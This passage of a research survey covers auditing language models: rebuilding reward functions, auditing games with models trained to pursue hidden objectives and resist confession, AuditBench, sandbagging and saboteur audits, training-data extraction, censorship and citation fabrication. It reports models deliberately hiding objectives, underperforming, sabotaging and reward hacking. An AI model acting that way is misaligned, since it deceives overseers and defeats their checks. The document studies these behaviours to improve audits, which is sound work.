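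Bou and colleagues also tested whether the method can show an auditor when its result is unreliable. They planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts and measured how much the possible rewards varied for the resulting text. This variation distinguished text from prompts with and without the keywords fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier alone scored 0.56 to 0.58.

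They interpret the disagreement as real ambiguity about the reward, partly because it correlates at 0.989 with how far a text lies from the training data. But for a linear reward this correlation is nearly automatic, because the variance of the score is a weighted sum of squared features and the distance measure is also built from squared features. High disagreement still suggests that a text is unusual, but it is little help in identifying which parts of the reward remain uncertain.

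### Five known rewards and a larger model

Beigi and colleagues ran the strongest of the three tests in *IR³*. They trained a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B separately with each of five existing reward models, which covered helpfulness, safety and general answer quality. They then rebuilt the reward with a 98-million-parameter network that learned to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also included four answers from the model before this training.

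The researchers had the true rewards, so they could compare the true and rebuilt scores for each answer. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rewards put all answers in the same order, ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of answer pairs in the same order. The top tenth of answers under each reward overlapped by 89% to 93%, which matters because reward hacking usually occurs among the highest scores.

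In the detailed results of *IR³*, only one of the five rewards reached a rank correlation of 0.89. Three reached 0.89 on the more lenient Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. These results don't support the introduction's claim that the correlation was 0.89 or higher in every configuration. ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that combines several objectives, had the lowest correlation on both measures. Of the five, it most resembles the mixed rewards in real releases, but one reward model is too few to show that mixing caused the low result.

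The rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers to 0.89 with 50,000. Doubling the data to 100,000 sets made no difference, and neither did a larger network. An outsider with both versions of a 7-billion-parameter model could generate 50,000 sets fairly easily. Doing the same for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters and long chains of thought would take far more compute.

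The team then trained the earlier model again on each rebuilt reward. GPT-4 chose the retrained models over models trained on the true rewards 46% to 49% of the time, where an even match would be 50%. Without retraining, the earlier model won only 18% of the time in a similar comparison, so training on the rebuilt rewards reproduced most of the change made by training on the true ones.

*IR³* also presents the low KL divergence between the retrained and original models as evidence of a close match. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the untouched model's divergence was already only 0.046 and retraining reduced it to 0.024. Some of the divergences also differ by a factor of ten between the appendix's text and its tables, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on them.

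DPO did slightly better than the rebuilt reward in the same comparison, with a win rate of 49.6%. It treated the trained model's answers as preferred and never produced a separate reward. Someone who only wants to copy a model's behaviour therefore doesn't need to rebuild the reward first. Rebuilding it is useful for auditing, because an auditor can examine a separate reward in detail.

#### Splitting the rebuilt reward into features

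Beigi and colleagues rebuild the reward using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe another network's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. A linear layer computes the rebuilt reward's score from the feature activations, so each active feature adds or subtracts a definite amount that an auditor can read.

Finding the features behind reward hacking requires examples of it, typically 100 to 500 answers that scored highly for the wrong reasons. The method flags any feature that raises the reward on those answers much more than it usually does. For a reward that favoured long answers, it flagged 22 features. GPT-4o read the passages that activated each one most strongly and summarised what they had in common. The features fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restating the same point, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. For a model that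 refused too many harmless requests, the 19 flagged features included stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety.

These features also helped detect other hacked answers. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used above, they scored 0.88 for the length problem, compared with 0.79 for a simple rule designed for it. Their advantage was larger for excessive refusals, which are harder to detect with a simple rule: they scored 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the rule.

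An auditor facing an undisclosed reward may not have several hundred examples of a fault, and one who does already knows that the fault exists. *IR³* acknowledges that this limits its use against unexpected hacking. The auditor could still use the method to identify which habits make up the fault, and could read through the other features for anything suspicious. But the published tests don't measure how often that search would find a fault nobody had listed.

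A reward written as a program would be easier to inspect than a network or a list of features. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write and revise reward programs until they account for an expert's behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, grid worlds and phone apps, where a short program can often state the goal. It is much less clear what program would express a preference for a tactful answer.

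### The implicit reward as a judge of new answers

The implicit reward needs no rebuilding, but it may be unreliable for answers unlike those seen in training. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with learning from an explicit reward. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) was among the first papers to find that the implicit reward ranks new answers less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same preferences.

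In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each in two ways on the same preference pairs. One version became an ordinary reward model. They trained the other as in DPO and used its implicit reward as the score. The table shows how often each version ranked two answers correctly, averaged over the six models. Guessing would give 50%.

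| Training pairs | Answers to judge | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New answers of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same answers, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New answers of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
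| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes poor generalisation under changed conditions as a broad weakness of the implicit reward. These results suggest the weakness is narrower, because the implicit reward did at least as well as the separate reward model when the subject changed, and did badly only when the wording changed and the subject stayed the same.

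A smaller experiment shows the problem with wording clearly. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four handwritten answers of each kind. The separate reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these answers perfectly. When the answers were reworded without changing their meaning, the separate reward model still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit reward got only about 2% right. That is far worse than guessing, so training had taught it to prefer agreement in the original wording and disagreement in the new wording.

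A language model's probabilities for the next word have to add up to 1. If training makes the model more likely to begin an answer with "Certainly", the extra probability has to come from other words that could have appeared there, and "Absolutely" may lose some even though it means much the same. A separate reward model instead computes its score from its internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the other.

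Razin and colleagues also ruled out the competing explanation that the implicit reward performs poorly because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, although the model couldn't produce any valid routes.

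If an auditor writes a short correct answer to separate correctness from length, a low log ratio might only mean that the wording differs from what the model learned to use. Scoring many wordings of the same answer, including some sampled from the models themselves, would be a sensible precaution. The effect may be weaker in released models, because reinforcement learning scores a much wider range of wordings than four handwritten answers. Razin and colleagues studied models trained on preference pairs, so their percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a model like R1.

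*Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a more favourable case for reading rewards out of probabilities. It starts from a model that has only been through supervised fine-tuning, and argues that such training is equivalent, under standard assumptions, to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The log probability of each token then equals a reward plus a shaping term that cancels over the whole answer. Subtracting a baseline gives a score for every token, which the paper uses for further reinforcement learning. This score can be useful for training, but it doesn't recover a reward function written by a developer, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't have one. It describes what the example answers had in common.

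### From these experiments to a released model

In all three reconstruction studies, the researchers chose the reward themselves, trained on it in a single stage, and kept the model from just before that stage. The formula for the implicit reward assumes almost exactly these conditions. Most of the true rewards came from one neural network that scored a single trait or general quality. None of the studies tried to rebuild the composite reward of a major release.

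Methods that compare answers from before and after training learn whatever distinguishes the two sets, and the reward may be only part of that. If researchers lack the reference model and use the base model instead, the easiest difference to learn may be a habit from supervised fine-tuning, such as opening every answer with a short summary. The rebuilt reward would then score summaries highly even though the developer never rewarded them.

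There are hints of this even in the controlled experiments. In *The Alignment Auditor*, the untrained models wrote toxic continuations for at most about a quarter of the high-risk prompts. Unless the team selected its test pairs for toxicity, most pairs contained no toxic text. A reward that detected only plainly toxic text and chose at random on the rest would then get about 63% of pairs right. The rebuilt rewards got 75% or more, so they must have used something else, possibly milder differences in toxicity, which the true reward also scored, or a habit of style that the model picked up during training.

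*IR³* provides the best answer to this objection, because its rebuilt rewards agreed well with the true ones across thousands of individual responses. But the two models differed only by one round of reinforcement learning, so almost every difference between them was connected to the reward. A harder test would add a change unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of opening with a summary, and check whether the method mistakes it for part of the reward. None of the three studies did this.

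Verifiable rewards would be even harder to rebuild. The true rewards in these experiments were all neural networks that judge text by how it reads, except in a small demonstration where Joselowitz and colleagues scored adjectives against a word list. A reward for correct mathematics depends on whether the answer is right. A network with 98 million parameters can't check a difficult proof, so it would probably learn the style of a successful answer instead. Some of the experiments also used short texts. The continuations in *The Alignment Auditor* were about 20 tokens long, whereas a reasoning model may write many thousands before it answers.

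For most major releases, only the developer could check whether an outsider had rebuilt the reward correctly. Tülu 3 is an exception, because Ai2 published the reward for the last stage of training and released the model from just before that stage. An outsider could rebuild the reward from that model and the final one, then compare it with the published reward.

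## Controlled audits with and without the reward

To look for what a model learned, an auditor can question it, examine its activations and search any available training data. None of this requires rebuilding the reward. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well these methods work. One team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to find that objective.

### The original auditing game

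In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models and to hide that it was doing so. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on most of these biases and hide why. They left a few biases out of this second stage. A model that exploits a bias it has only read about has probably learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

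Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers. The successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders like the one in *IR³*. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), interpretability tools had helped auditors succeed in this audit by letting them trace odd behaviour back to the training data.

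That data was unusually revealing because it described the rewarded behaviour in plain English, so an auditor who found the right documents had something close to a published reward. Ordinary preference pairs would have been less helpful, since the auditor would have had to work out what the preferred answers had in common. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, because the team that failed had neither.

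### Weights without training data

AI agents can replay an auditing game from the same starting point, whereas people can play it only once. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat access, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability.

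People who audit open-weight models usually have the weights but not the training data. Anthropic tested this situation in 2026 with the same target model. The auditing agent won 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool called a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

The new tool uses two further copies of the target model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that was trained without any of the data that gave the target model its objective. Its success therefore shows that the weights can be enough to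 uncover the objective, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time.

The 12% to 15% is close to the 13% that the earlier agent achieved with the data, but the set-ups differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool can replace the data. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Training the tool requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, which would be expensive for the largest open-weight releases. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on every auditing test improved early in training, but some got worse if training went on for long.

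### The open replication

Claude's weights aren't public, so outsiders couldn't study the original model directly. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model with its training data. They used the same documents about the 52 biases but replaced the later supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they used a classifier to count the biases each answer exploited, then paired the two answers that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. A further round of DPO taught the model to prefer answers that concealed its objective.

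The model learned to exploit both the biases it had trained on and the five that the team had held out. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made it exploit the held-out biases less than before. But another test raises some doubt about how general the objective became. The team described a new bias in the prompt and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician. The original Claude model's preference for the reward-model version grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

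The replication hides its objective better than the original. Two techniques can get around a model's refusal to confess. Having the original model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both techniques almost never worked on the replication after its concealment training. A sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary Llama model contained a feature that activated when the model exploited a bias. However, it also responds to chemistry and machine-learning text, and the team didn't run an auditing game to see whether anyone would have understood it.

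A later method got the replication to describe many more of its biases. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave hundreds of copies of Llama known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own habit. When they attached the adapter to the replication and asked 100 general questions, the answers described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. None of the answers mentioned trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer that cause from the biases.

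The adapter works best on habits that the model it was trained on didn't already have. In tests of two habits, models reported them 22% and 26% of the time when the habits were added later, but only 8% and 10% of the time when that model already had them. Someone auditing an open-weight release usually faces the second, harder case, because the developer hasn't published the model from before reinforcement learning. The adapter also makes models report habits they don't have, particularly ones from its training set.

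### Which tools helped in AuditBench

A single target model is a narrow basis for choosing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Of the four versions with each behaviour, two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. One version in each pair received weaker training against confession, and the other received stronger training that also penalised confessions directly.

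The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It had ordinary chat access plus one tool, and it never saw the training data. It investigated each model 16 times and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with another model generating the prompts | 58.0% |
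| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only through the model's inputs and outputs. The agent used them badly on its own, and in two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, it never used it. Some tools hindered the agent. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

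Success rates varied widely with the training method. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger kind. For this hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Reading activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it wherever the concealment training was stronger.

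The best tools seem to work partly by making the model reproduce its training data. Raw text completion, which imitates the format of documents, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. In another case, the hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the auditor had the model write user messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the auditor the clue it needed. An auditor with the training data could have searched it for the same clue. Many commercial chat services don't allow this kind of prompting, but anyone who downloads the weights can do it.

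Shenoy and colleagues reported 59% on AuditBench for an agent with their adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool at the time. AuditBench's results have since changed, and its best tool now reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looked. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) improved a related method by averaging the weights of models with different known habits, which gives the adapter more training examples. Models in AuditBench then described their hidden behaviour correctly 4.7 percentage points more often.

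### An audit that starts from the reward

An auditor who has the reward function can look for faults in it before anyone trains a model on it. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, did this for an AI agent that searches a collection of passages and answers questions with citations. They took existing answers, changed one thing in each to introduce a violation, and scored both versions. If the changed version scored at least as high as the original, they had found a loophole.

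The reward was

R₀ = 1.15a + 1.05g + 0.30c − 0.04t − 0.80v − 0.55h − 0.004ℓ

where a is answer quality, g is how well the evidence supports the answer, c is compliance with output rules, t is the cost of searching, v is the number of invalid actions, h is a measure of cheating and ℓ is length. The researchers tried three edits. They deleted all the searches, replaced a citation with one to a passage that didn't exist, or replaced it with one to a real passage that the agent had never retrieved.

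On 593 questions, the reward always scored the first two edits below the original. The third edit, which Liu and colleagues call citation laundering, succeeded 4.3% of the time with the first replacement passage they tried and 6.7% with the highest-scoring of up to eight passages. In answers from four models, the rate for the highest-scoring replacement was 13.7%.

The reward included a check for unretrieved citations. But the cheating measure h is an average of seven checks, so failing this one lowered the reward by only 0.55/7, or about 0.08 points. An outsider who read that the reward "penalises citations to passages the agent didn't retrieve" would reasonably have assumed that the loophole was closed. The researchers needed the coefficients to find the loophole and a reward they could run to measure it.

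An extra penalty of 1.2 for this violation eliminated every successful edit in the test, but adding more penalties brought some back. For example, replacing a citation raised the score by 0.81 under the original reward, and the extra penalty turned this into a loss of 0.39. A stricter reward kept that penalty and also deducted 0.8 for citing a passage outside the benchmark's list of supporting evidence. The original answer had broken that rule and the edited one didn't, so the edit now gained 0.41. Someone reading only a list of penalties would probably have judged the stricter reward safer.

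Liu and colleagues then trained two agents that differed only in the extra penalty. Only 18 of the 58,368 answers generated while training with the penalty incurred it. Training used GRPO, which compares answers within a group, with eight answers per group. The penalty affected these comparisons in 5 of about 7,300 groups. The agent trained with the penalty had citation precision 2 percentage points higher than the other agent. But there was only one training run for each reward, and the penalty affected so few groups that chance differences between the runs could plausibly explain the gain.

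The flaw was also rare in the finished agents. The agent trained on the original reward never laundered a citation in 3,840 test answers, while the one trained with the extra penalty did so seven times. Liu and colleagues accept that these numbers are too small to show a difference in either direction. Because a model can hardly learn to use a real loophole in its reward, an auditor who found one in a published reward would still have to test the model before calling it a fault of the model. The method finds only the loopholes that someone thinks to test for. For example, it checks whether the agent retrieved a passage, but not whether the passage supports the answer.

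### The argument over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's answers. With the weights, they can mount stronger attacks, examine activations and fine-tune the model to reveal hidden abilities. With the training methods, code, data, documentation and internal test results, which the paper calls outside-the-box access, they can examine how the developer built the model and design more targeted tests. A reward function would fall into this second category, which a developer may withhold from everyone even when it releases the weights publicly.

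The opposing view is that testing behaviour is enough. A model causes harm through what it writes and does, and tests measure this directly, whatever happened in training. They also don't depend on the developer's cooperation. And even a correct reward can be a poor guide to what a model learned, as with the agent that ran past the coin.

The experiments support using behavioural tests when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and didn't flag either of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they were doing. AuditBench also provides some support, since the agent found over a third of the hidden behaviours by chatting alone.

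Behavioural tests do much worse when a model conceals its objective. The team with only chat access lost the original auditing game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could identify models trained to underperform on purpose. The auditors began the main game after a practice round with easier models and 40 person-hours of work. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including some that used the weights, all failed to identify the underperforming models reliably. Their own adapter later gave a weak signal, with the two underperforming models reporting some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't underperforming.

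Training data isn't always enough either. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. The training examples were either harmless or encrypted, so a search of the data might have found nothing suspicious. The adapter, which worked from the weights, revealed that seven of the nine would comply with harmful requests, though its output never mentioned the cipher.

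On balance, these results support Casper and colleagues when the aim is to find out why a model misbehaves. The evidence that training records help is strongest in the original game, where the records nearly gave the answer. The evidence is weaker for the reward alone, because none of these experiments gave the reward to some auditors and withheld it from others. Someone could run that experiment with few resources by giving half the auditors in the Llama replication the list of biases and the classifier that scored them.

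### How planted objectives differ from ordinary ones

Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. AuditBench's models learned their behaviours in short, narrow rounds of fine-tuning. Research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that such fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A reward applied to millions of varied answers could have more diffuse effects. Many planted behaviours are also conspicuous. A user is more likely to notice chocolate in a recipe for onion soup than a slight tendency to sound too certain. Models trained on documents about their own biases have also learned words for those biases, which makes it easier to get the models to disclose them.

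In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to find. The researchers trained most of these models to resist the auditors' questions, whereas a model that picked up a habit of padding its answers may not have been trained to hide it. Nobody knows which of AuditBench's four training methods produces models most like released ones, and success rates vary so much between the methods that the average is a poor predictor of success in a real audit.

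The games also make success easier to recognise. In AuditBench, every model has a hidden behaviour, and there is no penalty for making ten guesses instead of one. The auditor of a released model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has no answer key to check ten suspicions against.

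## What outsiders have found in released models

Researchers' ability to trace a released model's behaviour to its cause depends mostly on which training records the developer published. Usually they have only the weights. A few developers also release checkpoints from between training stages, and fewer still release the preference data.

### Training examples that models repeat

With only the weights, outsiders can sometimes get a model to write out its own training examples. Models normally don't encounter the chat template's markers until after pretraining. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted models with little more than the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models wrote a user's question and an answer to it.

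Barbero and colleagues needed a model with public training data to check whether generated text matched real training examples, so they used OLMo 2. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In one match, both texts contained the same multiple-choice arithmetic question and correct answer, but different wrong options. The pair scored 0.99 for similarity of meaning but 0.70 for matching characters, below the usual memorisation cutoff of 0.9. The researchers estimate that matching by characters undercounts the extracted data by at least a factor of ten.

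That estimate depends on the cutoff score for a match in meaning, which the team set at 0.95 after looking at examples. Fairly small differences in score matter a lot, since text generated without the user marker averaged 0.86 and text generated with it averaged 0.89. As a more practical test, the team trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples. It came close to the original on most benchmarks but scored 50% on following instructions, compared with the original's 66%.

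Barbero and colleagues also tried Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning on public problems. The model repeated some of those problems word for word, then reasoned its way to the correct answer. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the answer and doesn't directly train the model to reproduce the question. For some problems, the probability of the model generating the question rose from about 10^-11 before reinforcement learning to 10^-5 afterwards. The team doesn't know why.

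For a verifiable reward, a problem and its reference answer are much of what an outsider needs to compute the score. In a further experiment, the team extracted 57,000 problems from a model it had trained itself, then used them to train a copy of the base model. The copy performed about as well on four mathematics benchmarks as the model the problems came from. However, an outsider would still have to guess any length penalty, format term or coefficient in the reward, and the extracted problems give no access to a reward model.

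The extracted examples are also an uneven sample of the training data, since models repeat some examples much more readily than others, particularly when similar text appeared earlier in training. When the team tried the method on a Qwen2.5 chat model, the model wrote a question about Python and a problem about nested square roots. Both look like training examples, but Alibaba hasn't published the data needed to confirm this.

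### Political answers from Chinese models

Researchers studying politically sensitive answers in Chinese models can likewise observe the behaviour but not the training data. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's status in Chinese and English, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, while DeepSeek's earlier chat model had scored 5 out of 10 in Chinese. R1's chain of thought included the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and a reminder to convey the One China principle. The paper infers that stronger reasoning came with more thorough censorship.

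According to DeepSeek's own documents, its harmlessness reward model evaluated R1's reasoning as well as its answers. If the people or models that labelled the reward model's training data marked departures from the official Chinese position on Taiwan as harmful, reinforcement learning would have made R1 more likely to express that position in its reasoning. But DeepSeek hasn't published those labels. Fine-tuning examples or Chinese-language pretraining text could have had a similar effect without any reward for it.

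Some refusals may come from content filters rather than the weights. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) asked models ordinary questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6, accessed through its native route, refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. The paper attributes the refusals to content filters. A filter on a company's server isn't part of the download, so an auditor should repeat the refused questions on a local copy before drawing conclusions about training.

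*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) provides better evidence that some of the behaviour is in the weights. It compared the internal activations of different models and found a feature associated with Chinese government positions in Qwen3 and in a version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then wrote 30 neutral questions, on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and media freedom, to measure how the feature affects answers. A server filter couldn't have produced a feature inside the network. However, the finding doesn't show which stage of training created the feature, or whether a reward was involved.

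Counting refusals can also miss most of the suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, found that outright refusals were relatively rare. More often, the model answered but left out relevant facts and judgments. It occasionally added language that matched official propaganda.

A good safety score can be hard to interpret when nobody knows what the developer rewarded. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with political influence campaigns, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China, the largest gap among 19 models. Low compliance usually counts as good behaviour on such a test, and it could result from training against propaganda. The benchmark's researchers think censorship explains part of the low compliance, because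 the claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. That is a reasonable inference from the answers, but it does little to explain how DeepSeek produced the pattern.

### Fake citations at each stage of training

Intermediate checkpoints let outsiders see when a behaviour appeared. Zain Naboulsi used them to study why language models invent references, and published his hypotheses and planned analysis in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) before querying any model.

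This comparison requires the same model before and after each stage of post-training, but developers of closed models sell only the finished product. If one closed model produces more fake citations than another, outsiders can't separate the effect of post-training from that of size, pretraining data and other differences. Many open-weight releases include a base model and a final one, but Ai2 also publishes the versions in between. Naboulsi used two sizes of Tülu 3 and one of OLMo 2, each as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in its final form, for 12 models in total.

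Each model answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases, then had a language model with web search recheck any the databases hadn't confirmed.

For the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fake citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final ones. The first figure is low partly because base models rarely cite anything. Only 5% of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for the final version.

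Most of the increase in fake citations came before any training on preferences or rewards. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fake citation were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times higher after preference training, and they stayed at 17 in the final models. For Tülu 3, the lack of change in the last stage fits the published reward, which covered mathematics and checkable instructions and had no term for citations. Someone with only the base and final models could easily have attributed the whole increase to reinforcement learning.

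When Naboulsi asked for citations, the share of answers with a fake one rose from 34% to 74% in the post-trained models but fell from 9% to under 1% in the base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations had a much smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The rate may not fall in all base models. Naboulsi later added three more models, and the Qwen2.5-72B base model responded like a chat model, with its rate rising from 48% to 72%. He doesn't know why. Alibaba may have mixed instruction-style examples into pretraining, which Barbero and colleagues describe as increasingly common. If so, the label "base model" doesn't reliably indicate what a model has already learned, and comparisons that start from such a model will underestimate the effect of this kind of training.

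#### Whether the reward caused them

A reward that counts citations without checking them would favour a model that invents them. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, such as how many there were. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answers higher than the base model's 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations. This makes reward hacking plausible but doesn't show that the preference data Ai2 used had the same weakness. Since Ai2 published that data, someone could check whether the preferred answers contain more fake citations than the rejected ones.

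Naboulsi expected a reward for looking well sourced to increase fabrication most on obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest, but he did not find that pattern. His verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because models that had only learned to follow instructions might also produce citations whenever asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the result.

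The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The database checks alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, and a single person supplied the labels. Naboulsi also corrected his registered procedure, which had accepted some database matches without review. The correction widened the gap between how the two groups of models responded to a request for citations from 34 to 48 percentage points.

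### From a harmful answer to the training pairs

When developers release preference data along with a model's weights, researchers can look for the examples behind a behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, did this first with OLMo 2 and then with the data for Olmo 3. The models learned from this data through direct preference optimization (DPO), so the preference pairs serve the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning.

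In the first study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri started with an unwanted behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. After DPO, the model often complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The version from just before DPO usually refused, and both versions refused without the word limit.

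They traced the behaviour in four steps:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered.
2. They ran both answers to each request through the earlier model, subtracted its activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's activations that represents the change in behaviour.
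3. They made the same subtraction for each of the 378,000 preference pairs, taking the rejected answer from the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by how closely they matched that direction.
4. They altered the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the training.

In the top pairs, the preferred answer did what the user asked and the rejected one was a refusal. In one pair, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In many others, the user asked for sexual or crude stories and gave detailed instructions on style.

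Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful behaviour by 63% on new prompts. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced it by 78%, but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out answers from the four most problematic models reduced the behaviour by 84%. These retraining results are much stronger evidence than the ranking alone, because they show that changing the data changes the behaviour.

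The dataset also contained pairs that trained the opposite behaviour. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal, in one case of a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The labels therefore followed no consistent rule about what to refuse, and a statement such as "we trained on preferences for helpfulness and safety" would not have revealed this.

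Removing suspect examples doesn't always work this well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tested variants of Goodfire's method and several alternatives on 25,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for an OLMo model. In ordinary fine-tuning data, many examples may each contribute a little to a behaviour, so deleting the most obvious ones can leave enough to teach it.

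#### Predicting behaviour before training

In the second study, *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for unwanted lessons in Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3, before training a model on them. They mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the safety tests on two Olmo models and a larger Llama.

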